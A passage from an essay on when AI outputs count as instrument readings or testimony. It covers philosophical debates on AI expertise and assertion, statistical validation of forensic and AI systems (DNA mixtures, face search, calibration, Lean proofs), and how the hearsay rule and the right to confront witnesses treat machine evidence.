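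Duede concludes that trust in deep learning needs a new kind of justification, which may come from experimenting on the models as scientists experiment on nature. Koskinen (2023) had raised a related worry in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, that philosophers usually take scientific collaboration to require trust between people who can answer for what they do. Peters (2024) responded in *Living with Uncertainty* that full transparency may be too much to demand, because scientists working without AI also draw uncertain conclusions from limited evidence. Critics could likewise reply that Duede asks for too much.

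Galileo's telescope is a problem for Duede too, because it shows that testing can sometimes be enough without theory. A thermometer is easy to test because mercury expands smoothly, so you can check it at 20 and 30 degrees and know what to expect at 25. A large network's output may change abruptly between two inputs that look alike to a person. But some learned systems are simple. If a small network converts two sensor voltages into a temperature, a laboratory can test it across the whole range of voltages, and its output can then be a reading. Duede's argument is much stronger for a face search or a chatbot, where no test could cover more than a tiny part of what users might enter.

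### When the model gives its reasons

Duede was writing about the interpretability methods of 2022, which mostly explained single outputs, for example by highlighting the pixels that had most influenced a classification. He said there was no good reason to believe that networks contain general rules that people could understand. Researchers have since worked out the method that some small networks learned for simple arithmetic, so at least some networks do contain such rules. By Duede's account, a network understood this way becomes a theoretical instrument. Understanding a language model this way is a far larger problem. Tracing what contributed to one of its answers does not show when people can rely on its other answers.

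Many language models now write out reasons before or with their answers, which bears more directly on Duede's comparison with experts. A reader can treat these reasons as a report of how the model reached its answer, or as an argument to assess on its merits. For a mathematical proof, only the argument matters, because anyone competent can check the steps, however the model found them. Duede agrees that opacity is irrelevant when people can verify an output independently.

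A chatbot's explanation of a patient's injury is harder to check. A doctor can confirm that the records show a delay, but calling the delay the "most likely cause" requires weighing it against other possibilities, and the written reasons may omit whatever decided the matter. A reader should therefore check the explanation as an argument, without assuming that it records what the model did. This problem is not unique to chatbots, since human doctors can also be wrong about why they reached a diagnosis.

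Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, suggests looking at the model, tools, records and reviewers together and asking whether a new error could be detected and change the output. If the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" comes from a calibrated laboratory test, then logs, reference standards and later checks can expose a mistake. A model that works from text alone might produce the same sentence because such numbers are common in such reports. Tools help only with certain errors. A model that runs its own code can correct it when a test fails, while access to records would help with a citation but would not measure the lead in a new sample. Reynolds presents this match between tools and tasks as a prediction for experiments to test. If it is right, the same chatbot could deserve to be trusted like an instrument when it relays the laboratory result, but much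 less when it answers from its training.

### Proposals for a third category

Freiman and Miller are among the philosophers who give AI outputs a category of their own, which they call "quasi-testimony". An output is quasi-testimony if it is in language, its designers made it resemble human testimony, and it conforms to standards like those for a person speaking in the same setting. Automatic gate announcements at airports and dates printed on photographs qualify, but brain scans don't, because they aren't in language. Other philosophers had held that a machine can assert something only if it is capable of insincerity. Freiman and Miller think this requirement is too strict because it would exclude the gate announcement, though they add that some machines would meet it. For example, a call centre's recording may tell callers that they are third in line because its designers think that number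 will keep them from hanging up.

Freiman and Miller added "quasi" because of four differences they saw between machines and people in 2020. Machines were not playful, could not leave the context they were programmed for, had no moral worth, and made errors that no person would make, such as charging a driver's credit card $81 billion for a tank of petrol. Chatbots now make jokes and change subject easily, which removes the first two differences. Freiman and Miller had said that such advances would require them to rethink the idea.

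We also can't tell whether an output is a reading or an opinion from whether it is quasi-testimony. A thermometer that speaks the temperature aloud gives quasi-testimony, but what it gives is still a reading. A needle showing a prisoner's risk of reoffending doesn't give quasi-testimony, even though it shows something much closer to an opinion.

Freiman proposes a separate category, "technology-based belief", for beliefs based on natural-language claims from a source that is not human. Philosophers who study instruments ask whether the device and the user's senses are reliable. They would examine the green light on a phone charger and the eye that sees it, but neglect the claim that the battery is full. Philosophers of testimony do examine claims, but they assume a human speaker. A later paper, *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024),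 uses the term "AI-testimony". Iizuka objects that Freiman gives only a rough sketch of technology-based belief, without conditions for when such a belief is justified. Bell (2026), in the master's thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects more broadly that revising concepts does little to answer practical questions such as which AI to rely on. Bell would treat a chatbot as if it were a human testifier, in the way that scientists use a model, while keeping track of where the likeness fails.

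Iizuka argues that whether a source is a testifier or an instrument depends on how the user treats it. Someone who takes an answer at face value treats the source as a testifier, while someone who uses the answer as a clue to something else treats it as an instrument. People can also treat each other as instruments. In a famous but possibly untrue story, the investor Joseph Kennedy sold his shares before the 1929 crash because a shoeshine boy had told him to buy. Iizuka found that when ChatGPT translated philosophy into Japanese, it often rendered "defeat", a technical term for undermining a justification, with the ordinary word for losing. A translator who knows about this error can correct it every time.

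For users who do take answers at face value, Iizuka gives a simple model. Let *a* be the share of the AI's claims that are true, and *b* the chance that the user correctly judges a claim to be true or false. If the user believes only the claims that pass this filter, the share of those beliefs that are true is:

*ab* / [*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)]

With an AI that is right 60% of the time and a user who judges correctly 90% of the time, this is 0.54/(0.54 + 0.04), or about 93%. A mediocre source can therefore be useful to a discerning reader. But the model assumes that the user is as good at rejecting falsehoods as at accepting truths. If the user accepts 90% of the true claims but also 60% of the false ones, because they are equally fluent, the result falls to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.24), or about 69%. That is not much better than the 60% the user would get by believing everything. Iizuka leaves open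 how well people can tell true AI claims from false ones. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus surveys the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and argues that chatbots present a new difficulty.

Iizuka's account has the advantage of describing what people do, since a lawyer and her client may use the same answer in different ways. But treating a chatbot as an instrument does not make its answers stable. In the insurance experiment described earlier, small changes in wording often reversed a model's verdict, so a correction that works for one phrasing may fail for another.

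### Can an AI be an expert?

Philosophers also disagree about whether an AI system can have expertise or be an epistemic authority, a source so much better placed than you on a subject that you have reason to defer to it. In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Termine and Facchini (2024) argue that an AI system cannot have expertise, however accurate it is, because it lacks the required intellectual abilities and relation to understanding. They hold that a person who makes good use of an AI system can form a hybrid with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. They also allow AI a weak authority in certain contexts, according to IBME's *New Publication*, a summary from an institute at the University of Zurich.

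Rico Hauswald would instead revise the definition of authority. As Bell explains, an authority is usually defined as a person who has superior knowledge or ability and passes on information through testimony. Hauswald points out that people already defer to some things that do not testify or have no beliefs, and he proposes a definition under which AI systems can qualify. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, also counts some systems as "artificial epistemic authorities" because they have proved reliable and superior to their users, then asks whether their verdicts should replace the user's own reasons.

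Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, opposes Hauswald's argument that artificial authorities are possible. "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without concern for the truth. In a reply published by the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, Hauswald asks in his title why there shouldn't be reliable bullshit machines. The question is fair, since a thermometer can be reliable without any concern for the truth.

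The philosopher Boisseau argued in 2026 against comparing AI with human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, answer that the comparison was meant to show only that AI could be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They think AI is a new case in which "instrument" and "expert" need not exclude each other. Žliobaitė (2026), in *AI in Science*, comes to a similar view by studying measurement. Instruments that learn take over inferences that scientists used to make, which blurs the boundary between instrument and agent even if the AI has no strong agency. DNA software, for example, uses laboratory measurements but also applies assumptions that geneticists would otherwise have to defend in person.

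The dispute is partly about the word "expert", but it also raises the practical question of what understanding adds to accuracy. Suppose a radiologist notices an artificial hip in the scan of a patient who has never had surgery, and realises that somebody has mixed up the files. A program that is equally accurate on ordinary scans might miss the error and diagnose the wrong person. If understanding matters because it helps in such unexpected situations, testers can check how an AI handles them. A system that did well would deserve much of the deference people give an expert, whether or not philosophers called it one. If it failed, there would be no grounds for treating it as an authority outside the conditions in which it had tested well.

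### Can a chatbot assert anything?

An expert witness asserts things and so vouches for them. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that language models cannot do this. The argument starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that conversation is a cooperative activity. A cooperative speaker takes the listener's goal properly into account and acts on it, which Almotahari calls "discursive respect". When one party to a joint activity shows such respect, the other owes it in return, or else is free-riding. People do not owe language models this respect, so the models do not show it and are not cooperative speakers. Since assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge as cooperative speakers do, language models cannot assert.

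Almotahari has a reply to the claim that models at least make quasi-assertions. If quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, models can't make them either. If it doesn't, it passes on knowledge in a different way than humans do, perhaps closer to the way a reliable clock does.

The argument is weakest in its step from helpfulness to moral debt. A chatbot adjusts its answers to what the user seems to want to know. Someone could hold that this is enough to pass on knowledge in the ordinary way without creating any duty to respect the chatbot. Almotahari would answer that a disposition that creates no such duty isn't respect. The conclusion then depends on a moral view that many people who rely on chatbots have no reason to share. It is also limited, because people can learn a great deal from instruments such as clocks.

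The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that people who assert something imply that they believe it. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models whether sentences of this form made sense, using 200 different statements. Overall, the models, like people, accepted them less often than ordinary sentences and more often than plain contradictions. When the speaker was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, which removes the absurdity, acceptance rose by 40 percentage points on average, and by 53 when the models reasoned before answering. Acceptance of ordinary sentences rose by only 15 and 6 points, respectively.

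The models thus seemed to distinguish asserting a sentence from reciting it. Zheng and colleagues then asked them what they would say in various situations and, separately, what situation a speaker might be in when making each remark. The two sets of answers did not match, and reasoning made mismatches more common. In their written reasoning, the models tended to recall the paradox and apply a rule about it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have picked up which sentences sound absurd, but not a rule that anyone making an assertion has to follow.

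The experiment does not settle whether models can assert, since it was about how they interpret and choose remarks, and a philosophy student might also answer by recalling a textbook. But it is a reason for caution about phrases such as "I believe" or "I am fairly sure" in a chatbot's answer. An honest colleague uses those words to report a state of mind, whereas a chatbot's use of them is only as reliable as its record of being right when it gives such answers.

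### When is reliability enough?

Sosa's standard is nearly sufficient for a reading. A thermometer doesn't need to be sincere or give reasons if people have tested it under the conditions of use and nobody has rigged it, as Volkswagen's engineers rigged their cars. The same is true of an AI output that people can score against known answers in similar cases. They should check the resulting belief the same way whether they call it instrumental or testimonial.

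A good track record is a less complete reason to trust an AI system's opinions, because some questions have no agreed answer to score against. A chatbot's record on insurance disputes can show how often it agrees with most ordinary people about what a term means, but not whether a court should use that meaning. A user needs to see the reasons for such a choice to dispute it, as they would with a human expert. Sincerity matters with people because an expert may know the answer and hide it. With an AI system, the corresponding worry is mainly about what the people who designed it or wrote the prompt stood to gain.

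Even a chatbot with a perfect record could not take responsibility for a mistake. If a doctor checks the chatbot's account of an injury against the records, considers other possible causes and signs the report, the conclusion becomes the doctor's own testimony, and Goldberg's test applies as it did to Penny. A doctor who merely forwards the chatbot's paragraph is more like the constable's paperboy, except that nobody in the wife's position knows the answer.

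## How can an AI system be shown to be reliable enough?

Developers usually show that a system is reliable through validation, which means testing it on cases with known answers. For a breath test, a laboratory can use air containing a measured amount of alcohol. For a face search, it can use photographs of people it has already identified. Known answers are much harder to find for a diagnosis that good doctors dispute. Someone must also decide how many mistakes are acceptable. A program that confuses two faces once in fifty comparisons may be fine for sorting holiday photographs, but the police should not arrest anybody based on its matches.

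### How much can a test without errors prove?

The 2016 report *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), describes what a good validation study requires. The study should use many samples that resemble those in real cases. Those taking the test should not know the answers, and the researchers should fix their plan in advance. People with no stake in the result should run or oversee the study, and several separate groups should reach similar results. Keeping the answers from an AI model is difficult because its training data may include the test questions, in which case its score would partly measure memorization.

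For a system that compares samples, testers need to report both the false positive rate (how often it declares a match between samples from different people) and the sensitivity (how often it finds a real match). They also have to decide how to count cases where the system gives no answer. PCAST imagines a method that returns 990 inconclusive results and 10 false matches in 1,000 tests. If the inconclusive results are counted, its false positive rate is only 1%, even though every match it declared was wrong. A chatbot that declined most questions could look accurate in the same way.

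A program that makes no errors in 300 trials may still have a true error rate above zero, because a program that errs occasionally can pass a short test by luck. If the true rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 300 trials, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test therefore rules out error rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. For *n* trials without an error, this limit is approximately 3/*n*, because *e*⁻³ is about 0.05. PCAST calculates that only 25 trials without an error are still compatible with a true rate of about 1 in 9.

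By the same rule, a developer who claims a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 needs about 300,000 comparisons without a false match. Photographs of only 1,000 different people provide enough, because they make 499,500 pairs. But the pairs are not independent, since each face appears in 999 of them, and the 1,000 people may include very few of a type that the program handles badly.

Even an accurate error rate can mislead people about a search. Suppose the police search a gallery of one million faces with a program that really does have a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. They should expect about ten false matches. If the culprit is in the gallery and the program finds him, he is one of about eleven candidates. PCAST gives a general formula for the positive predictive value, the chance that a declared match is right:

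PPV = *B* / (*B* + *O*)

Here *B* is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, and *O* is the odds against a true match before the test. If the program never misses a true match, *B* is 100,000. For any one face in the gallery, *O* is about a million to one, so the PPV is 1/11, or 9%. If the culprit has only an even chance of being in the gallery, the PPV falls below 5%. The detectives might instead have a suspect they consider as likely as not to be the culprit, and use the program only to compare his face with the photograph. Then *O* is 1, and a match is right 99.999% of the time, with the same program and error rate.

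Detectives can still use the eleven names as leads if they look for other evidence. If an eyewitness picks out one of the eleven, that is weaker evidence than it seems, because the program chose them all for their resemblance to the culprit.

### Testing DNA software on the right samples

An error rate holds only for cases like those in the test, a concern Duede also raises about deep learning. Žliobaitė adds that when an instrument learns, its training data become part of the measuring procedure, so two programs may measure the same quantity in systematically different ways. A laboratory that has validated one version of a program therefore can't assume the results hold for a retrained version.

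DNA software shows how narrow the tested range can be. PCAST considered DNA analysis well established for stains from one person and for simple mixtures of two. For more complex mixtures, it found published support for some programs, but only when the mixture came from three people, the person who contributed least had left at least 20% of the intact DNA, and the sample held more DNA than the program's required minimum.

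Beyond that range there was little evidence. PCAST counted two published tests of TrueAllele on four-person mixtures, using 7 and 17 different mixtures, and two of STRmix, using 2 and 3. A medical geneticist validating an important diagnostic test would typically use hundreds of samples. The programs' developers had also carried out most of the studies. In comments on the review, STRmix's developers questioned the scientific basis for the limit, given the research already published. Buckleton told the council that laboratories had tested many more samples but had not yet published the results, which meant other scientists could not check them.

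In an addendum, PCAST treated a sample's complexity as part of what defines a method. On this view, good results with single-person stains are little evidence of reliability on a three-person mixture to which the suspect may have contributed only 1%.

Eight years after the council's review, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, published its own, *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2024). In it, Butler, Iyer and colleagues argue that nobody should apply a general claim of reliability to a particular case, because cases vary too much in the number of contributors, how much DNA each left, how badly it has degraded, and how many alleles the contributors share. They say an expert should instead have test results from known samples as complex as the one in the case, and they set no maximum number of contributors. This standard is stricter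 than a fixed limit in some ways, since a three-person mixture doesn't pass automatically, but a four-person mixture can pass if the test results are good.

Butler and colleagues had hoped to assess reliability from public data. They found that the data lacked the necessary detail and that most proficiency tests for analysts used samples from one person or simple two-person mixtures with plenty of DNA. Several laboratories invited them to inspect validation studies privately, but they declined because outsiders would then have had to trust NIST instead of the laboratories. *When algorithms testify* (2026) notes that analysts still oversee the important decisions, so laboratories also need to test them together with the software.

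After public comments on their draft, Butler and colleagues also concluded that a general assessment was not feasible, largely because there is no true likelihood ratio to compare with the program's. But testers can still check likelihood ratios in bulk without knowing the right ratio for any one person. They can calculate a ratio for each of many people known not to have contributed to a mixture. If the program's probabilities are right, at most 1 in 10,000 of these people should get a ratio of 10,000 or more, because the ratios of non-contributors must average 1. Multiplying a DNA profile's ratio by how common the profile is among non-contributors gives the probability that a contributor has it, and those probabilities add up to 1 across all profiles. If more than 1 in 10,000 non-contributors had ratios of at least 10,000, they alone would push the average above 1. A program that gives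 such ratios to 5 in 10,000 is therefore overstating the evidence.

The tests should also include people like those in the case. Flores, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Decreased accuracy of forensic DNA mixture analysis*, simulated mixtures for 83 human groups and counted how often the analysis implicated somebody who had not contributed. These false inclusions were more common in mixtures with more contributors and in groups with lower genetic diversity, whose members share more alleles and so are more likely to fit a mixture by chance. In one such group, the rate reached nearly 1 in 100 for six-person mixtures. Using reference data from a genetically distant population tended to raise the rate further. The simulations used one open-source program and left out complications such as drop-out, so they are better evidence of this pattern than of the error rates of TrueAllele or STRmix.

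### Scoring forecasts against what happened

Testers can check whether a program's forecasts are calibrated once the outcomes are known. If a program gives each of 200 patients an 80% chance of recovering within a month, about 80% of them should recover. Chance alone would rarely shift that share by more than about 6 percentage points, so a result of 65% would show that the program was overconfident.

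Good calibration is not enough, since the program that printed "30%" for every prisoner was well calibrated but could not tell them apart. The Brier score rewards both calibration and telling people apart. For each forecast, the tester counts the result as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts the stated probability, and squares the difference. The score is the average of these squares, and lower is better. In a population where 30% reoffend, printing 30% for everybody scores 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. A program that correctly gave half the prisoners a 10% chance and the other half a 50% chance would score 0.17. Exaggerating those chances would worsen its expected score, which is best when the stated probability is the true one.

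Testers should choose events that happened after the developer finished training the model, or the results may already be in its training data. Forecasts are harder to test when people act on them. If a hospital treats every patient whom a program flags as likely to collapse, and the treatment works, correct warnings will look like false alarms. If a parole board keeps everyone with a high score in prison, nobody learns how many of them would have reoffended. A hospital can avoid this problem by running the program for a few months without showing doctors its forecasts, then comparing them with what happened. A parole board has no such easy option, because it must still decide whom to release during the test.

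Users also need to understand the confidence a system states. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, discuss a robot that helps the police explore dangerous buildings, such as a suspected bomb laboratory. If its screen labels an object "door, 100%", a novice may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that testers should judge the reliability of the whole process by which a person forms a belief, including what the person does with the output. On their view, the police would need to test officers using the object-recognition software as well as the software itself.

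### When the right answers are themselves opinions

For many questions, the only available answers are experts' opinions, and experts can disagree widely. PCAST describes a study in which Dror and Hampikian gave 17 examiners a DNA mixture from a real rape case. The two original examiners knew that one suspect had implicated another man, and they concluded that they could not exclude him as a contributor. The 17 did not know this; one agreed with the original conclusion and 12 excluded him. If a developer had used the original conclusion to label a training example, the program would have learned from an opinion that most of the 17 rejected.

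Expert consensus is not necessarily a reliable standard for testing an AI system. The main supplier of proficiency tests for American forensic examiners compares each answer with the test-takers' consensus, not with the truth. A program that did well by this standard would be good at imitating examiners, including their shared mistakes.

Testing programs by how often they agree with expert labels can rank a worse program above a better one. Suppose that experts label yes-or-no cases correctly 90% of the time. A program that is right 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to theirs, will agree with the labels in 86% of cases (0.95 × 0.9 when both are right, plus 0.05 × 0.1 when both are wrong). A program that copies the experts exactly will agree in 100% of cases, although it is right in only 90%. Having three experts vote on each label would raise the labels' accuracy to about 97% if their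 errors were independent, but experts who trained from the same textbook may make the same mistakes.

An output that depends heavily on judgment can still have a measurable error rate when there is a fact that testers can establish independently. They can mix DNA from known people, or compare a radiologist's opinion with a later biopsy. PCAST recommends this approach for human experts, in "black-box" studies that ignore how examiners reason and count how often they are right about samples of known origin. Two such studies of fingerprint examiners could not rule out false positive rates as high as 1 in 306 and 1 in 18, respectively.

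Sometimes no further fact would settle a disagreement among experts, as when the Thai bar examiners split two to one over a missing citation. Testers can then report what share of experts gave each answer and check whether the program's output reflects the split. If a program gives the majority's answer with 99% confidence when a third of the experts reject it, the user won't learn about a disagreement they should know about. But even output that matches the split perfectly only shows what the experts think, and the dissenting third may have the better argument.

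### When the system is better than its graders

If a program is more accurate than the people who wrote the answer key, many of its apparent errors will be errors in the key. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a leading specialist about a day or less. With web access and no human hints, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. Without web access, it got 46 right.

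The researchers at first marked several more of the model's answers wrong for not matching the answer key. When they consulted the physicists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. In every case, the corrected solution agreed with the model's answer.

The physicists could settle these disagreements because each problem had a definite answer. Where the natural answer was a formula, Chandra and colleagues supplied values for the quantities in it and asked for a number. In one problem, for example, the model had to calculate how quickly hypothetical particles called axions turn into light in a solid, for two particular masses. Because the answers were numbers, the researchers didn't need another language model to judge whether two differently written formulas were equivalent. Lucky guesses were also very unlikely, which matters because graders usually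 recheck the key only when an answer disagrees with it. If the model and a physicist had used the same mistaken formula from a published paper, their agreement could have hidden the error.

Even these questions left some room for interpretation. After the final runs, Chandra and colleagues found that two prompts had not fully specified their conventions, so they changed the answer key to accept the ones the models had used. The only problem GPT-6 Astra missed with web access was to find an equation that generates a given curve, and solving it requires some play with the terms of the question.

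With a score of 49 out of 50, the model's true error rate on similar problems could still be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence. But the result is strong evidence that the model can do this kind of calculation, because the problems came from many specialities and no single physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. It doesn't show that the model can choose which problems are worth solving. Chandra and colleagues found current agents weaker at that, but they relied on their own experience because there is no answer key for what physicists should find interesting.

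### Answers that carry their own check

Readers can judge a mathematical proof without knowing its author's track record, but checking a long one by hand is slow and people miss errors. So mathematicians increasingly write proofs in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. An AI system that produced nine faulty proofs for every sound one could still be useful, because the kernel would reject the faulty ones.

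Chandra and colleagues list a conjecture about percolation, the mathematics of how connected paths form at random, among the open problems that AI agents have recently solved. Its proof has a Lean version. The conjecture concerns an endless grid in which each link between neighbouring points is open with the same probability and otherwise closed. Below a critical value of that probability, the open links form only finite clusters, and above it some of them join into an infinite one. The theorem is that all the clusters are still finite at exactly the critical value.

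Readers can accept the Lean proof without trusting the AI system or the company that built it. They do have to trust the kernel, which is much easier to examine than a language model, and any assumptions the proof adds to Lean's usual ones, which Lean can list. They also have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, including how it defines the grid. If the definition accidentally allowed only flat grids, for which mathematicians settled the question decades ago, the proof would be sound but would not answer the open question.

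A mismatch of this kind can be easy to miss. Suppose a bank asks an AI system to prove that its software never lets a customer withdraw more than the account holds. The system writes this as "balance − withdrawal ≥ 0", and Lean accepts the proof. But if the system declared both amounts as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), subtraction in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The statement is then true of every withdrawal, including one of £5 from an account holding £3, so even a correct proof of it doesn't show that the software prevents overdrafts.

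Someone who understands the original question therefore has to read the formal version. Authors can make this easier by explaining it in ordinary mathematical language. Chandra and colleagues, for example, cite a written guide to the Lean proof about percolation. The reader still has to use judgment, but about a page or so of definitions instead of a long proof. The need for judgment can't be reduced this way for a medical diagnosis, because no set of formal rules links a patient's symptoms to their cause.

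### Can a good record justify belief?

Most AI outputs don't come with a proof, so users have to rely on evidence about how often the system is right. Reliabilist philosophers think this can be enough, because they hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) defends a version called computational reliabilism, which doesn't require anyone to inspect the program's inner workings.

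Durán looks for three kinds of evidence that a system is reliable: technical performance, such as low error rates and robustness to changes; sound scientific concepts behind the program; and scrutiny by a wider community through debate, trials and replication. A high test score is not enough on its own. One of his examples is a network that two researchers trained to recognise criminals from photographs of their faces, with an accuracy of about 95%. Almost all the evidence for it came from matching facial features across the training and test photographs. The work drew on no theory of why people commit crimes, so there was little reason to expect the result to hold elsewhere.

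The philosopher Paul Humphreys objects that some errors matter more than their frequency suggests. A face-recognition program might identify thousands of suspects correctly and then make one egregious mistake. The mistake would hardly change the program's error rate, but Humphreys thinks it can be reason enough to stop calling the program reliable. Durán illustrates the problem with the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds into its flight. Its guidance software came from the Ariane 4, where it had worked well. The Ariane 5 flew faster, and one velocity value was too large for the format the software used to store it.

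Durán replies that the right response to an error depends on its cause. Users should run the program again under similar conditions. If the error does not recur, it may have been bad luck, and they can still regard the program as reliable. If the conditions have changed, as when people began wearing masks in the pandemic, users should suspend their trust in the program under the new conditions until the developers have adapted it, but they can still trust it on uncovered faces. If somebody finds a better indicator of reliability that conflicts with the old one, users must switch to it.

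Developers sometimes overlook a question. NarxCare, an American program that uses prescription records to flag possible drug misuse, flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name. In such cases, Durán relies on doctors and the wider community to notice the problem and, if necessary, overrule the program. Durán admits that these measures will probably not cover every case, but argues that any theory of when to trust algorithms has the same problem, and that no theory could meet a standard that allows no serious errors.

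The advice about changed conditions is sensible, and resembles how PCAST approved DNA software only within a tested range. The advice about random errors is less convincing, because errors that are random in single cases can still occur regularly across many. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in one run out of 1,000, a second run will almost certainly not repeat the error. But a hospital that asks it 1,000 such questions a day should expect about one dangerous answer daily.

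Most of the reply also concerns what to do after a serious error is discovered, which is too late for the person the program misidentified. Ordinary testing often won't reveal the problem sooner. A test of 300 cases has a 97% chance of missing an error that occurs once in 10,000. Testers are more likely to find it if they try unusual cases, such as masked faces or pet owners, but they can only try cases they think of.

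Testers can also build Humphreys's point into the statistics by weighting errors by the harm they do. A program that makes one error in 10,000 cases, each costing £1 million, does as much damage on average as one that makes one error in 100 cases, each costing £10,000. Schmidt and Blatt similarly argue that the standard for calling a process reliable should depend on the moral stakes. PCAST says that methods for identifying the source of a forensic sample should certainly have a false positive rate below 5%, and perhaps much lower. No validation study can settle the exact figure, because it depends on how bad a wrongful conviction is compared with a missed culprit.

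### Matching the test to the output

A judge applying the validation factors in draft Rule 707 would first need to know whether a study suits the kind of output in dispute. A long list of correct face matches, for example, can't be used to judge whether a diagnosis is right.

| Kind of output | Suitable validation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Physical measurement, such as temperature or breath alcohol | Comparison with reference standards across the range of use | Drift, damage and conditions outside that range |
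| Match with a known answer, such as a face comparison | Error rates on many independent, realistic cases, with an upper limit and the size of any gallery | Rare errors and poorly represented groups |
| DNA likelihood ratio | Known mixtures as complex as the one in the case, and a count of high ratios among non-contributors | The effect of disputed settings in the particular case |
| Forecast, such as a reoffending score | Calibration and Brier scores on events after training | Outcomes that change because people act on the forecast |
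| Calculation with a definite answer | Unpublished problems, with experts rechecking every disagreement | Errors that the system and the answer key share |
| Expert classification, such as a diagnosis | Later outcomes or samples of known origin where possible; otherwise several independent experts, with their disagreements reported | Mistakes common to the experts |
| Formal proof | A proof checker, and a person who compares the formal statement with the question | A flawed definition that the reader overlooks |
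| Value judgment, such as which error rates should be equal | No accuracy test; users can examine the reasons and see whether rewording changes the answer | Whether the underlying values are right |

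## Do the hearsay rule and the right to confront witnesses apply to machines?

A validation study shows how a system performed on the cases it was tested on, but in court, the person whom the evidence hurts usually also wants to question its source. If a neighbour testifies that the defendant ran a red light, his lawyer can ask her where she was standing. Two American rules protect the chance to ask such questions. The hearsay rule keeps many second-hand statements out of civil and criminal trials, and the Confrontation Clause of the Sixth Amendment gives criminal defendants the right to face the witnesses against them. Judges have mostly held that neither rule covers a machine's output, but they have found it much harder to decide how the rules apply to the people who run the machine.

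### Why courts keep out second-hand statements

Suppose Ann tells Bob that John ran a red light, and Bob repeats this at trial to prove that John did. Ann may have lied. She may have meant a different John, mixed up two accidents in her memory, or seen the light from a bad angle. Even if Bob is honest, he can't settle any of this. Lawyers call these possibilities the hearsay dangers: insincerity, ambiguity, faulty memory and misperception.

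In notes included in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), the drafters of the federal rules wrote that witnesses should ideally testify under oath, in front of the judge or jury, and subject to cross-examination. They suspected that the oath had lost some of its force and described the faith in cross-examination as a "belief, or perhaps hope". They also accepted that some hearsay is better evidence than much live testimony, which is why the rule has many exceptions.

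The hearsay rule applies only when a party offers a statement to prove that it is true. A car company that cancels a dealer's franchise can show the court customers' complaint letters to explain the decision. The letters are not hearsay for that purpose, because the company is not trying to prove that the complaints were justified.

The hearsay rule doesn't cover machines because Rule 801, reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Article VIII. Hearsay (Rules 801-807)*, treats speech, writing or conduct as a statement only if a "person" meant to assert something by it. Roth finds nothing about machines in the drafters' notes. She suspects that modern codes limited hearsay to people mainly because lawyers wanted to keep using bloodhound evidence. If a dog's tracking counted as a statement, it might be inadmissible because the dog can't be cross-examined.

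### A blood test and a marker on a map

In January 2004, a US Park Police officer stopped a driver, Dwonne Washington, and smelled the drug PCP. Three technicians at a military laboratory later tested Washington's blood, partly with a gas chromatograph, an instrument that separates a mixture into its components. The instruments printed about 20 pages of data. Only the laboratory's director, Barry Levine, testified, although he had not seen the blood or run any of the tests. Washington argued that the printouts were the technicians' hearsay and that he had a right to question the technicians.

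A federal appeals court rejected this argument by two votes to one. Writing for the majority in *United States v. Washington*, Niemeyer (2007) reasoned that no person had looked at the blood and concluded that it contained PCP. The technicians could only have read out the same printout that Levine had. The claim therefore came from the machine, and a machine cannot make a statement under Rule 801. Niemeyer contrasted the chromatograph, which derives its data from the sample regardless of what the operator thinks, with a telephone, which passes on what the caller says.

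Niemeyer treated doubts about the machine's calibration, or about whose blood was in it, as questions of authentication. Authentication requires a party offering evidence to show that it is what they claim, and for a machine's result they can do so by showing that the process is accurate. Washington had not raised such doubts. In dissent, Judge Michael attributed the results to the technicians because they had helped produce them. He thought the defendant, not the court, should decide whether cross-examining them was worthwhile.

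The majority was right that the technicians knew nothing about the blood's chemistry beyond what the machine printed. But each page also listed the sample's identity and dilution factor. If a technician had switched two tubes, the machine would have detected PCP correctly, but the page would have attributed it to the wrong person.

The same question arose over a map in the case of Paciano Lizarraga-Tirado, whom Border Patrol agents arrested one night in January 2003. Prosecutors charged him with illegally re-entering the United States, but he said he had still been in Mexico, waiting for a smuggler's instructions. One agent had recorded the position with a handheld GPS device. At trial, prosecutors used a Google Earth satellite image in which a marker at those coordinates was clearly north of the border. The defence could question the agent about her GPS record but not about the marker, because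 she had not made it and no witness explained who had.

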